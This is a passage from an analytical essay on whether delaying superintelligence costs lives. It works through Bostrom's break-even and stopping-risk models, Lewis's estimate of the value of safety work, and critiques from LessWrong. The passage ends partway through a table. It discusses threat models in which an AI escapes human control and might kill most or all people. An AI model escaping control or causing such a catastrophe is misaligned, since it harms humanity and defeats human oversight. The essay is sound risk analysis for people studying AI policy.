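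A superintelligence might find ways to test drugs faster. It could simulate the body well enough to rule out most bad drugs before any patient took them, or find a blood test that shows within weeks whether a treatment will extend life. Doctors already rely on such indirect measures in some fields. They use blood pressure, for example, because drugs that lower it usually prevent strokes. But showing that a measure predicts survival can itself take years. Dying patients might also choose to take promising drugs without waiting for trials. More of them would then receive a cure early, but more would also take harmful drugs.

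In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, which is critical of the technology industry, the host fears that AI companies are using a false medical promise to justify a dangerous race and avoid regulation. The guest, physician Emilia Javorsky, argues that this is partly what is happening. But the obstacles to medical research don't prove the title's claim, because slow trials are a reason to expect a cure later, not to think it will never come. The example of the ten-year lag shows that delaying AI can cause just as many deaths even if the cure comes late.

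None of the people in this dispute is neutral. Amodei's company sells AI, and Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower development. Their forecasts deserve more scrutiny for that reason, but they could still be right.

### Whether narrower AI could do the work

Delaying superintelligence would cause far fewer deaths if most of the new medicine could come from AI that poses no risk of extinction. One candidate is *narrow AI*, which is built for one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs, but it isn't useful for other kinds of task. Several of Andreessen's own examples are also narrow AI, such as a car that avoids crashes, which doesn't need to surpass human experts in chemistry or diplomacy.

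A commenter on the essay *The costs of caution* argues that developers could slow some kinds of AI without slowing all of them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may lead to dangerous capabilities, but medical AI, robots and self-driving cars mostly work differently. Developers could therefore be cautious with language models while continuing to work on the others. The commenter acknowledges an exception, since a language model might itself automate medical research.

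That exception has become more important. Language models have gone from writing plausible paragraphs to proving new theorems and designing viruses, so the systems people want to slow down are increasingly the ones that could do general scientific work. Virus design also shows why the medical benefits are hard to separate from the danger, since the knowledge needed to stop an infection may also be enough to cause one.

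Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, reject the narrow alternative for a different reason. They think the biggest barrier to better medicine is that the world economy is too small and lacks the infrastructure to support transformative treatments. If that's right, even a brilliant drug-design program would achieve little on its own, and society would need AI that could expand the whole economy, which means general AI. All three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so this conclusion suits their business.

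Child deaths give some support to the view that saving lives depends more on economic growth than on new discoveries. About five million children die before their fifth birthday each year, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Those children need money, clean water and a nearby clinic more than they need a discovery. Rapid growth could provide all of that, but so could foreign aid, which carries no risk of extinction and could begin today. And if the economy has to grow before treatments can spread, launching superintelligence will save few people in the early years, however many it saves later.

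A death counts against delaying superintelligence only if nothing else could prevent it. Suppose a successful launch would prevent a third of all deaths, and narrow AI could prevent half of those just as soon. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay would then cause about 9 million deaths instead of 19 million, and lowering the risk by about 0.11 percentage points would offset them. If narrow AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths that superintelligence would, the toll would stay close to 19 million.

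Whether slowing AI costs lives also depends on what the delay restricts. A limit on the largest general models would leave hospitals free to use programs that read scans and laboratories free to predict the shapes of proteins. A ban on all research into better algorithms would stop much of that work, so the objection is stronger against this policy. Exempting medical systems can weaken the objection, but each exemption would need checking because a company could describe almost any general model as medical.

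Narrow AI is unlikely to provide everything that accelerationists hope for. Halting ageing may require a system that understands biology as a whole and can run thousands of experiments and learn from them, and such a system might be dangerous too. The case for narrow AI is strongest for particular diseases. If it can cure those but not ageing, the remaining reason to hurry is the prospect of a very long life, and the number of deaths a delay causes depends almost entirely on whether such a life is achievable.

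### Failing to save and killing

Andreessen's word "murder" raises a separate question from his count. If a year's delay would leave 20 million people dead who could have lived, would anyone who voted for the delay have killed them?

In the LessWrong discussion, a critic of the argument contrasted a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure with a factory that releases a carcinogen. Patients may wish the scientist had kept working, the critic argued, but only the factory has harmed them and could be sued. On this view, cancer causes the patient's death, while whoever slowed the research only failed to prevent it, and people have no general right to benefit from other people's future work.

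A defender of speed replied that a pause is nothing like a surgeon's retirement. A gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and a government that forbids companies to develop a cure uses force in the same way. The difference doesn't matter to the patient, who dies whether the surgeon retires or is stopped.

The reply is a good one, because a legal pause does more than withhold help. Someone who holds a lifeguard back from a drowning swimmer is worse than a bystander who stays on the beach. But in that comparison, holding the lifeguard back protects nobody. If he were about to drive a boat through a crowd of other swimmers, stopping him could be right, even though the drowning swimmer would die. A government that delays superintelligence may likewise be trying to protect everyone, including the patients.

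Drug regulators are in a similar position. When they require another trial, some patients die before a good drug reaches the market. Critics call these deaths an "invisible graveyard" because the victims of a slow approval never learn what would have saved them, while the victims of a bad drug appear in the newspapers. The host of the Center for Humane Technology podcast attributes the same idea to accelerationists. The tendency to overlook these deaths is real, and regulators should count them. But hardly anyone calls regulators murderers. Murderers intend to kill or at least show extreme disregard for life, whereas a regulator who asks for safety data is trying to save lives and may misjudge how.

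The accusation of murder would also apply to too many people. If preventing a rescue and failing to carry one out were both murder, anyone who bought a holiday instead of malaria nets would be guilty. Some philosophers think we should give away far more than we do, but few of them would call our failure to do so murder, and Andreessen does not accuse investors of murder for funding games instead of vaccines.

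Those who think causing a death is worse than allowing one should apply that distinction to both sides of the decision. People who launch and fail will have killed everyone, though not on purpose, while people who wait will have allowed disease to kill those they might have saved. Someone who considers causing a death twice as bad should halve the figures in the table, so even the ceiling of 0.76 points falls to 0.38. At ten times as bad, it falls to less than 0.08. A legal pause blocks a rescue rather than just failing to provide one, so the right multiple is probably lower than for an ordinary failure to help, but it still favours waiting.

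Surgery also differs from launching superintelligence because a heart patient agrees to it after hearing the odds, whereas most people have never agreed to the risks of a launch. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would do wrong even if the operation improved the patient's chances. Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Defenders of speed can reply that a delay needs consent too, and nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to one. But a delay leaves the dying with the illness they already had, while a launch exposes them to a new danger.

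Many consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, reject this distinction. For them, 20 million deaths from cancer are as bad as 20 million deaths caused by a machine, provided that the victims lose equally good lives. They should also reject Andreessen's accusation, since on their view a delay is right if it saves more people than a faster launch would have cured. The total view is consequentialist in this sense, and so is Bostrom's calculation for people alive now, which counts a year of life lost to disease the same as one lost to superintelligence.

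## When launching beats never launching

The simplest calculation in Bostrom's 2026 paper offers only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. People alive now have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, which keeps their mortality at a young adult's level. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. A launch with catastrophe probability p therefore raises life expectancy if

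(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching beats never launching as long as the chance of success is more than one in 35, which means the chance of failure, p, must be below about 97%. At 97%, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would have had. The *break-even risk* is the value of p at which launching and never launching are equally good.

In Bostrom's model, someone has a 78% chance of being alive in ten years if nobody launches, and about a 3% chance after a launch with a 97% risk. Launching has the higher average, 42 years, only because people would live so long in the unlikely case that it succeeded. Someone who values their thousandth year less than their fortieth would accept less risk.

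Bostrom told a LessWrong reader that he picked the figure of 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that a launch can raise life expectancy even when the risk is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or hint at the opposite.

### What the 97% depends on

If life is equally good before and after the launch, the break-even risk depends only on the ratio of people's remaining years with and without a launch. If success doubled those years from 40 to 80, the break-even risk would be 50%. At 400 years it would be 90%, and at a million years 99.996%. Most of the increase comes from the first few centuries, so it makes little difference whether people would live for 1,400 years or far longer.

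The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. If a year has quality q0 before the launch and the mortality hazard is m0, a person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted life-years without superintelligence. After a successful launch, the figure is q1/m1. Launching is better than never launching if

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Bostrom gives the break-even risk for two lifespans and three levels of quality:

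| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Quality of life matters most when people gain only 20 years. But on the usual scale, where full health scores 1, better health alone can't make life ten times as good. If people average 0.8 today, perfect health for everyone would make life 1.25 times as good, and the break-even risk for a 20-year gain would be 47%. A larger improvement would have to come from something else, such as wealth, free time or better company.

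Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative. He doesn't count the possibility that superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides, or copy people's minds into computers and keep backups. But counting these would hardly change the result, because the break-even risk is already close to 100%. His more generous assumptions affect it much more. He supposes that every launch that doesn't kill everyone brings the long lifespan, that people will never get it any other way, and that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime.

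Suppose instead that a launch that leaves everyone alive has only a 10% chance of bringing the long lifespan, and otherwise changes nothing. People's life expectancy after such a launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the break-even risk would be about 77%. That figure is not Bostrom's, and only the first row of this table comes from his paper. The others apply his method to different inputs:

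| Assumption | Years without a launch | Years after a launch that kills nobody | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's own | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 10% chance that the launch brings long lives | 40 | 176 | 77% |
| 1% chance that the launch brings long lives | 40 | 54 | 25% |
| 10% chance that other research brings them anyway | 176 | 1,400 | 87% |
| 10% chance from the launch and, separately, 10% from other research | 176 | 298 | 41% |
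| 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, with or without a launch | 29 | 93 | 69% |

A launch with a 10% risk beats never launching in every row, but a launch with a 90% risk beats it only in the first row. So the claim that people alive now could gain from a fairly risky launch holds up much better than the 97% figure.

The rows about other research reflect a complaint from a reader on LessWrong, who found it strange that Bostrom modelled the progress of safety research in such detail but gave no probability that ordinary medicine would cure ageing by itself. Bostrom noted that progress in longevity medicine had so far been slow.

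Another reader asked who would receive the treatment. If a tenth of humanity got it, average life expectancy would be 176 years, the same as if everyone had a 10% chance of getting it. But if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it, the average would rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

In the go/no-go model, Bostrom's heart patient differs from someone playing Russian roulette because the patient can gain years of life by taking the risk. A player with one bullet in six chambers has a 17% chance of dying, and surviving doesn't lengthen the player's life. The break-even risk is therefore zero, and even a revolver with a thousand chambers would be a bad gamble. A heart patient might live six months without an operation and 15 years after a successful one. The break-even risk for that patient is 97%,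 so a bypass that kills a few patients in a hundred is an easy choice.

Bostrom directs his analogy against writers such as Hunt and Yampolskiy, whose 2023 article was titled *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. A launch might well be more likely to kill us than one pull of the trigger. Bostrom could still have a point, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette don't have a fatal illness, unlike the patient in his analogy.

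Bostrom's surgery analogy makes launching superintelligence look more urgent than it is for most people. His patient expects to live only several more months, so a better surgeon who arrives in five years will be too late. Someone with 40 years left can usually wait that long. The break-even risk is about 97% for both, but the patient has a much stronger reason to have the operation now.

Surgeons also know the odds from thousands of earlier operations. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so any value of p is a judgement rather than a measured death rate.

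One critic in the LessWrong discussion objected that a failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch also kills the patient's children and prevents all later generations. A defender of the analogy can reply that children already alive will also die of ageing or disease without some great advance in medicine. On Bostrom's figures, even a child with 70 years ahead has a break-even risk of 95%. This reply doesn't apply to people not yet born, who would lose their only chance of life and gain nothing from the attempt to extend ours. The simplest person-affecting view gives that loss no weight.

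Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If a medieval alchemist had offered a potion that would either kill everyone or let them live for 1,400 years, Bostrom's inequality would have favored drinking it as long as it had more than a one-in-35 chance of working.

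The example seems absurd partly because no alchemist's potion had anything like a one in 20 chance of working, and a realistic estimate would have counted against using it. If the chance really had been one in 20, the calculation would have favored using it, even though the most likely result was that nobody born since the Middle Ages would have existed. The objection doesn't show that Bostrom's arithmetic is wrong, but it is a strong reason not to decide the question by the simplest person-affecting view alone.

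### Why the model cannot recommend launching now

Launching now can be far better than never launching and still be worse than waiting. If p is 50%, people live 700 more years on average if superintelligence is launched now and 40 if it never is. If ten years of research would cut p to 10%, launching then would give them about 990 years, even allowing for those who die during the wait. The go/no-go model leaves out this option, so it can't show that launching now beats waiting. The break-even risk is therefore not the level at which people should stop waiting and launch.

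Hardly anyone argues that superintelligence should never be launched. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and hope that genetically engineered geniuses will help the world prepare for it. For people alive now, a delay of more than a century is much the same as never launching, so the calculation also applies to such proposals.

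In Bostrom's model, a launch with a 99% risk of annihilation gives people 14 more years of life on average, fewer than the 40 they can expect without it. The model therefore does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider disaster almost certain. It is a stronger argument against banning superintelligence indefinitely over a 10% risk, because a launch at that risk gives people 1,260 years on average. Supporters of such a ban need to dispute the lifespan it assumes after a successful launch or appeal to something other than the life expectancy of people alive now, such as the interests of future generations.

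### Killing 97% to lengthen the lives of 3%

A reader on LessWrong thought that footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper, which lets p stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, undermined much of the argument. Suppose superintelligence could give 3% of people 1,400 years each, but only by killing the other 97%. For every hundred people, the three survivors would live a total of 4,200 years, compared with 4,000 for all hundred without superintelligence. The go/no-go model therefore favours launching, a choice the reader expected almost everyone to find morally reprehensible.

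The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than this massacre, because the massacre would leave survivors who could rebuild, and that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the massacre. On this argument, people who accept the gamble must either accept the massacre too or admit that they are being purely selfish.

Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97% under the given assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The simple model ignores how years of life are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable, so he then built more complicated ones. His reply fairly describes what the formula can establish, but he invited the criticism by heading his table of break-even risks "Acceptable AI-risk".

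He also suggested two reasons for treating the cases differently. One is that going out and killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good or bad. This reason counts against a lottery, but not against a launch whose makers know in advance that the 97% will die as a side effect. That deal is just as horrible, even though nobody goes out to kill anyone.

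His other reason is that a random selection would give everyone the same chance but leave a few people with centuries of life and the rest with nothing. The reader admitted overlooking this difference. It is real, but the gamble avoids inequality mostly by leaving nobody alive. Anyone who relies on the difference has to accept that the massacre would be better if the last 3% died as well, and it is hard to see how it would be.

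The reader maintained that the objection also applies to Bostrom's later models, if the 97% is replaced with whatever risk remains at launch. A 10% risk would be compared to killing about 800 million people so that the others can live for centuries. Most people would refuse that too, which suggests they care about more than the total number of years lived.

In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom points out that an AI that escapes human control might not kill everyone. He infers that the highest tolerable probability of launching such an AI could be above 97%, plausibly as high as 100%. If it killed everyone in half of all cases, for example, even a launch certain to go out of control would carry only a 50% risk of extinction. But this reasoning assumes people who survive a loss of control still get their 1,400 years. If the AI spared them but gave them no new medicine, they would gain nothing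 from the launch, and no risk of extinction would be worth taking.

### What safety is worth to people alive now

A person-affecting view that accepts a risky launch can still place a high value on making it safer. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) argues that, contrary to common belief, preventing extinction matters even if the total view is false. He estimates its value to people already alive, assuming no superintelligence or life extension.

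The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and a project that would reduce that risk by a hundredth for $1 billion a year. On these figures, each $1 billion would save about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges instead of single values and got an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

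Lewis called this a good buy. It compares well with extra spending on health care in rich countries, though not with the best global health programmes. His inputs are rough, and a project only a tenth as effective would cost ten times as much per year of life. He points out that people who dispute the result because of its inputs are disagreeing about facts, not about the moral status of future people.

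If only people alive now count, the same reduction in risk is worth less in ten years than it is today, because some of the people it would have protected will have died by then and people born since don't count. This view therefore favours funding work on dangers that are close.

Lewis mentions very long lives only as a possible extra benefit of survival, but with Bostrom's lifespans that benefit is far larger than all the others. If a launch is going to happen anyway, cutting its risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive, or about 115 billion years in total. Even if the improvement cost a trillion dollars, that would be less than $10 per year of life, about a thousandth of Lewis's average. Neither author makes this calculation, but it follows from their figures. The prospect of a 1,400-year life makes people willing to accept a dangerous launch,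 but it also gives them a great deal to gain from a safer one.

Safety research can backfire if it leads someone to launch who otherwise wouldn't. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a government cares only about its own citizens' life expectancy and puts the risk of extinction from a launch at 99%. On Bostrom's figures, it has no reason to launch. If new techniques then cut the risk to 90%, a launch would give its citizens 140 years on average instead of 40. The government would now have a reason to launch, and humanity would face a 90% chance of extinction instead of no launch.

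## How long to wait when waiting reduces the risk

The go/no-go model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The next model in Bostrom's paper also covers every launch date in between. During a delay, safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe, but people continue to die. The model calculates which launch date gives people alive now the most years of life on average. Its only inputs are the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens today, the rate of safety progress, and people's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch.

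### The stopping risk

Suppose each year of research removes 10% of whatever risk remains. If a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, a launch next year would have an 18% chance, and in the two years after that the chance would fall to 16.2% and 14.6%. The risk halves about every six and a half years but never reaches zero. If g is the share of the risk that a year of research removes, the catastrophe probability of a launch after t years is

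p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

Converting g to r turns the yearly steps into a smooth decline. When g is 10%, r is about 0.105.

People's expected years of life consist of those they live before the launch and those they live after it. To get the later years, they have to survive until the launch, which has a probability of e^(−m0t), and the launch has to succeed. They then live for another 1/m1 years on average, or 1,400 on Bostrom's figures. The total is

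E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t)) / m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1.

If the launch is today, the first term is zero and the second is (1 − p0) × 1,400, as in the go/no-go model. If the launch is put off forever, the second term shrinks to zero and people get their ordinary 40 years.

The best launch date is the one at which people would gain as many expected years of life by waiting a little longer as they would lose. If the risk is 50%, another year of research lowers it by about five percentage points. Each point removed adds 14 years of life expectancy, so the research adds about 70 years, and people also live one more ordinary year before the launch. But they have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a 50% chance of 1,400 years, which subtracts 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. If the risk is only 10%, the research lowers it by one point, which adds 14 years, while the chance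 of dying before the launch subtracts 31.5, so launching is better.

In general, waiting gains r × p / m1 years of life per year from the lower risk, plus the one ordinary year, and it costs m0 × (1 − p) / m1. The two sides are equal when p is

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

This is the *stopping risk*. People should wait while the catastrophe probability is above it and launch when research has brought the probability down to it, which takes

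t* = (1/r) × ln(p0 / p*)

years. At 10% safety progress a year, the stopping risk is 18.6%. If the risk today is 50%, people should wait 9.4 years. If it is 20%, they should wait eight months, and if it is 5%, they should launch at once.

The eight-month figure is sensitive to how fast research reduces the risk. If research removed 9% of the risk each year instead of 10%, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately, and at 12% it would be to wait almost two years. An error here would make little difference, because waiting the eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The 9.4-year wait for a 50% risk matters far more, raising life expectancy from 700 years with a launch today to about 910.

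The wait also changes little if people would live much longer than 1,400 years after a successful launch. If they lived for a million years, it would shrink from eight months to five. Assuming a modest extension changes the wait more. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the stopping risk would be 6.4%, and people facing a 20% risk should wait almost 11 years.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

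One might expect people to wait longer the more quickly research makes a launch safer. In fact, the wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety progress speeds up:

| Risk removed each year | Stopping risk | Wait if the risk today is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
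| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When progress is slow, waiting a year loses more life than it saves. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, a 50% risk falls by half a percentage point in the first year, which saves seven years of life, while deaths during that year lose 17.5. When progress is very fast, waiting is well worth it, but only for a short time. At 90% a year, a 50% risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, and the best time to launch is a few months before the end of the second year.

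The longest waits therefore come from moderate rates of progress. With a 50% risk today, the wait is longest when research removes about 8% of the risk each year, and even then it is under ten years. With a 20% risk, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 3.3 years.

If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the stopping risk equals the break-even risk of 97%. Waiting then gains only ordinary years of life, so the choice is again between launching now and never. Häggström points out that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice under the model even when the risk is 95%. In the basic version, this happens only if research removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year. If someone expects faster progress, waiting is the better choice in that version, however pessimistic they are about a launch today.

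The entry for a 95% risk and 1% progress differs from the one in the forum version of Bostrom's paper, which gives 14.3 years. That version repeats the entry for an 80% risk, where 14.3 years is correct. A reader who had programmed the model reported that the entry for a 95% risk should be about 31.4 years. The formula confirms this and reproduces every other entry in the table.

The same reader objected that, in the model, it is often best to launch while the risk is still very high. If the risk today is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people launch at a risk of 32%, when they could have waited a few decades for it to fall close to zero. The drawback of waiting is that many people would die first. After 40 years, the risk would be down to about 6%, but at a death rate of 2.5% a year, 63% of the people now alive would be dead. Life expectancy for everyone alive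 now would be 507 years with that wait, compared with 774 if they launched at 32%. The best time to launch therefore depends heavily on the death rate.

### The total view in the same formula

On the total view, births make up for ordinary deaths, so waiting causes a permanent loss only if humanity goes extinct in the meantime. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* therefore uses the background risk of extinction in place of ordinary mortality.

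Suppose the background risk is h a year. Humanity then has a probability of e^(−ht) of surviving until a launch in year t, and a probability of 1 − p(t) of surviving the launch. The best date is the one that makes the product of the two as large as possible. Waiting a little longer improves the odds of a successful launch by r × p and loses h × (1 − p) to other disasters, so the stopping risk is

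p* = h / (h + r).

This is the formula for people alive now with h in place of m0, and with m1 set to zero because a successful launch ends the danger.

If h is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the launch risk each year, the stopping risk is 0.94%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, humanity should wait 29 years, while people alive now should wait eight months on Bostrom's figures. The starting risk and the rate of safety progress are the same in both cases. The waits differ mainly because a person's yearly risk of dying, 2.5%, is 25 times humanity's yearly risk of extinction, 0.1%.

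The wait depends on the logarithm of the stopping risk, so at 10% progress each tenfold fall in the background risk adds only about 22 years. Humanity should wait eight years if the background risk is 1% a year, and 51 years if it is 0.01%. If natural disasters were the only other danger, and their risk were Ord's upper limit of one in 1,000 per century, it should wait 73 years.

Even without any background risk, the wait would eventually end. If humanity had a billion good years ahead of it, each year of delay would lose a billionth of the future. If research removed a tenth of the remaining risk every year, it would take about 160 years to bring a 20% risk down to about one in 100 million, the point where another year of delay would no longer be worthwhile. The ten million years in *Astronomical Waste* is only the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify.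 It is doubtful that research could keep up that rate for so long, and if progress slowed, the best time to stop waiting would change.

The two ways of counting differ most when safety progress is slow. If research removes 1% of the risk each year, a 20% risk is already far below the stopping risk for people alive now, so counting only them favors launching immediately, while counting everyone who could live favors waiting 79 years. If research removes 50% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years for people alive now and about seven years for everyone who could live. Faster safety research reduces the conflict between the two ways of counting, even if no one changes their mind about the value of future people.

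If safety research progresses slowly enough, the total view leads to the same answer as the person-affecting view. Suppose research removed only 0.1% of the launch risk each year and the background risk was also 0.1% a year. On the total view, waiting would then be worthwhile only while the launch risk was above 50%. At a risk of 20%, humanity should launch immediately, because waiting would add more risk from other disasters than research would remove from the launch.

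The two hazards also cover different disasters. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people alive now even if humanity later recovered. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a war that would kill a fifth of the world's people but leave the rest able to rebuild. This risk adds 0.1 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of dying and nothing to h. Someone who fears such a war more than extinction has a reason to want an earlier launch for the sake of people alive now, provided that superintelligence would prevent the war and that its approach would not provoke one.

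### Death rates that rise with age

The eight-month wait is based on a 2.5% annual risk of death. This is about three times the share of living people who actually die each year, 0.76%, because it assumes the same death rate at every age. *From Gompertz to AI* (Orfanos, 2025) describes the actuary Benjamin Gompertz's 1825 observation that death rates rise exponentially after early adulthood.

The best launch date depends on how many people die during the wait, and two populations can have the same life expectancy but very different death rates over the next ten years. If everyone were certain to live exactly 40 more years, for example, the launch could be delayed 39 years to make it safer, and nobody would die during the wait. This difference does not affect the go/no-go model, which compares only the averages, 40 years and 1,400.

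A more realistic assumption is that the death rate among people alive now starts at 0.76% a year and rises as they age. If it rises by 3.7% a year, their average remaining life is still 40 years, the figure Bostrom uses. This curve is also a simplification, but it matches the number of people who die each year. The death rate takes 32 years to reach 2.5%, so the constant hazard of 2.5% is too high for about three decades and too low after that.

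Over the first eight years, 18% of the people now alive, or about 1.5 billion, die under the constant hazard. Under the rising hazard, 7% die, or about 560 million. The model counts the difference of nearly a billion deaths against waiting, although most of those people would still be alive.

The stopping rule works as before, except that the death rate now changes over time. If h(t) is the yearly death rate in year t among those of today's people who are still alive, the stopping risk in that year is

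p*(t) = (h(t) − m1) / (h(t) + r).

At 10% safety progress, the stopping risk is 6.1% today instead of 18.6%, and it slowly rises as people age and have less time left. A launch risk that starts at 20% falls to the stopping risk after about eight years, when both are 8.3%. Replacing the constant death rate with a realistic one therefore lengthens the wait from eight months to eight years. Bostrom did not make this calculation, but it uses his inputs except for the death rate.

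Assuming a rising death rate, waiting eight years to launch would raise people's life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,200. Assuming a constant death rate, the same wait would lower it to about 1,050.

The exact length of the wait depends on how quickly the death rate rises. If ordinary medicine keeps improving, the rate may rise by only 2.5% a year, which would give people 49 more years on average and lengthen the wait to nine years. Adding a 0.1% yearly background risk of extinction, which would also kill people alive now, shortens the eight-year wait by about eight months. In both cases, the wait is still much longer than the original eight months.

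The LessWrong reader who wanted a probability that ordinary medicine would cure ageing came close to this objection by complaining that Bostrom's paper takes the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The description also fits the model's constant hazard, which gives everyone, including children, a 2.5% yearly chance of dying. In rich countries, that risk is typical of people in their seventies.

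In later versions of the model, Bostrom has the death rate drop to one in 1,400 or double to one in 20 around the time superintelligence becomes possible. Those versions still start from one in 40, so they don't test a different starting figure. He also recognises that young and healthy people can wait longer than the old and sick. In the note at the top of the forum version, he recommends not fixating on the specific numbers, and he told a reader that the models mostly illustrate general patterns.

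Replacing the constant hazard with the realistic one doesn't change the general pattern. Low risks still favour an early launch, high risks still favour a wait, and waits of several decades remain unusual for people alive now. But at 10% safety progress, the level of today's risk above which people should wait falls from 19% to 6%. Someone who puts today's risk at 10%, for example, should launch immediately under the constant hazard but wait about three and a half years under the realistic one.

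Medical progress before the launch would lengthen the wait further. Even with the constant hazard, halving the death rate to 1.25% would extend the wait from eight months to six and a half years. Bostrom notes that progress could have this effect even if people only foresaw the treatments. He imagines that everyone becomes confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now, because people would face today's death rate for only five years and a tenth of it for the other 45. If death rates before the launch fell to the level expected after it, the stopping risk in the basic model would be zero, since a launch would no longer lengthen people's lives.

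### Whether the launch date keeps receding

Another reader on LessWrong suspected that following the model would mean never launching. Suppose the model gives an optimal delay of three years. A year later, the people then alive also have 40 years left on average, so the model might again give three years, and so on for ever.

With a constant hazard and steady safety progress, the launch date stays the same when people repeat the calculation. After a year of research, the starting risk is lower and they have one year less to wait. The stopping risk stays at 18.6%, and the launch takes place when the actual risk falls to that level. The date would recede for ever only if the research stopped while the risk was still too high.

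With realistic death rates, the reader's worry is partly right. The eight-year wait is based only on people alive today, whose death rate rises to about 1% by then. But people who repeated the calculation in year eight would also count the children born in the meantime, who are very unlikely to die soon. If the death rate of the whole population was still 0.76%, the stopping risk would be back at 6.1%, and they would wait longer. They would launch after about 11 years, three years later than planned, when the risk would be low enough even with the newcomers counted.

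Bostrom describes a similar danger in a footnote. If the people who control the launch always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, each new set of decision-makers may have its own reasons to delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries about it more if a single dominant actor or an international body decides. The formula suggests that such a body would delay for a long time but not forever. If its members always had a yearly death risk of 0.1% and thought only of themselves, they would launch once the risk from launching had fallen from 20% to about 0.27%, which would take 41 years at 10% progress.

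Bostrom also mentions that decision-makers could repeatedly set a launch date and lose their nerve when it arrived, however much safety research had been done. People often give far more weight to what is about to happen than to what comes later, so someone may resolve to go swimming and still balk at the cold water each time they reach the edge.

### The three waits compared

The waits below all assume that research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year. The waits for people alive now also assume that a successful launch gives them an average of 1,400 more years of life. The middle column of waits is based on the rising death rate, and the last column uses Binder's formula.

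| Catastrophe probability today | People alive now, constant hazard of 2.5% | People alive now, death rate rising from 0.76% | Total view, extinction risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 15 years | 38 years |

If the risk is 20%, the assumed death rate also affects how quickly safety research must reduce the risk for any wait to be worthwhile. Counting only people alive now, research must remove more than 9.2% of the risk each year if they die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, but 2.6% is enough at the realistic death rate of 0.76%. On the total view, 0.4% is enough. Nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the risk, but someone who expects about 5% a year and considers only people alive now should favour an immediate launch at the higher death rate and a delay at the lower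 one.

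## How the value placed on a longer life changes the answer

The basic timing model counts every year of life equally. A year in the 28th century is worth as much as next year, and 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Few people think about their own lives this way, so Bostrom refines the model in three steps. He discounts later years, allows life after the launch to be better than life before it, and lets each additional year count for a little less than the one before. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait changes as follows:

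| Refinements included | Wait if the risk today is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
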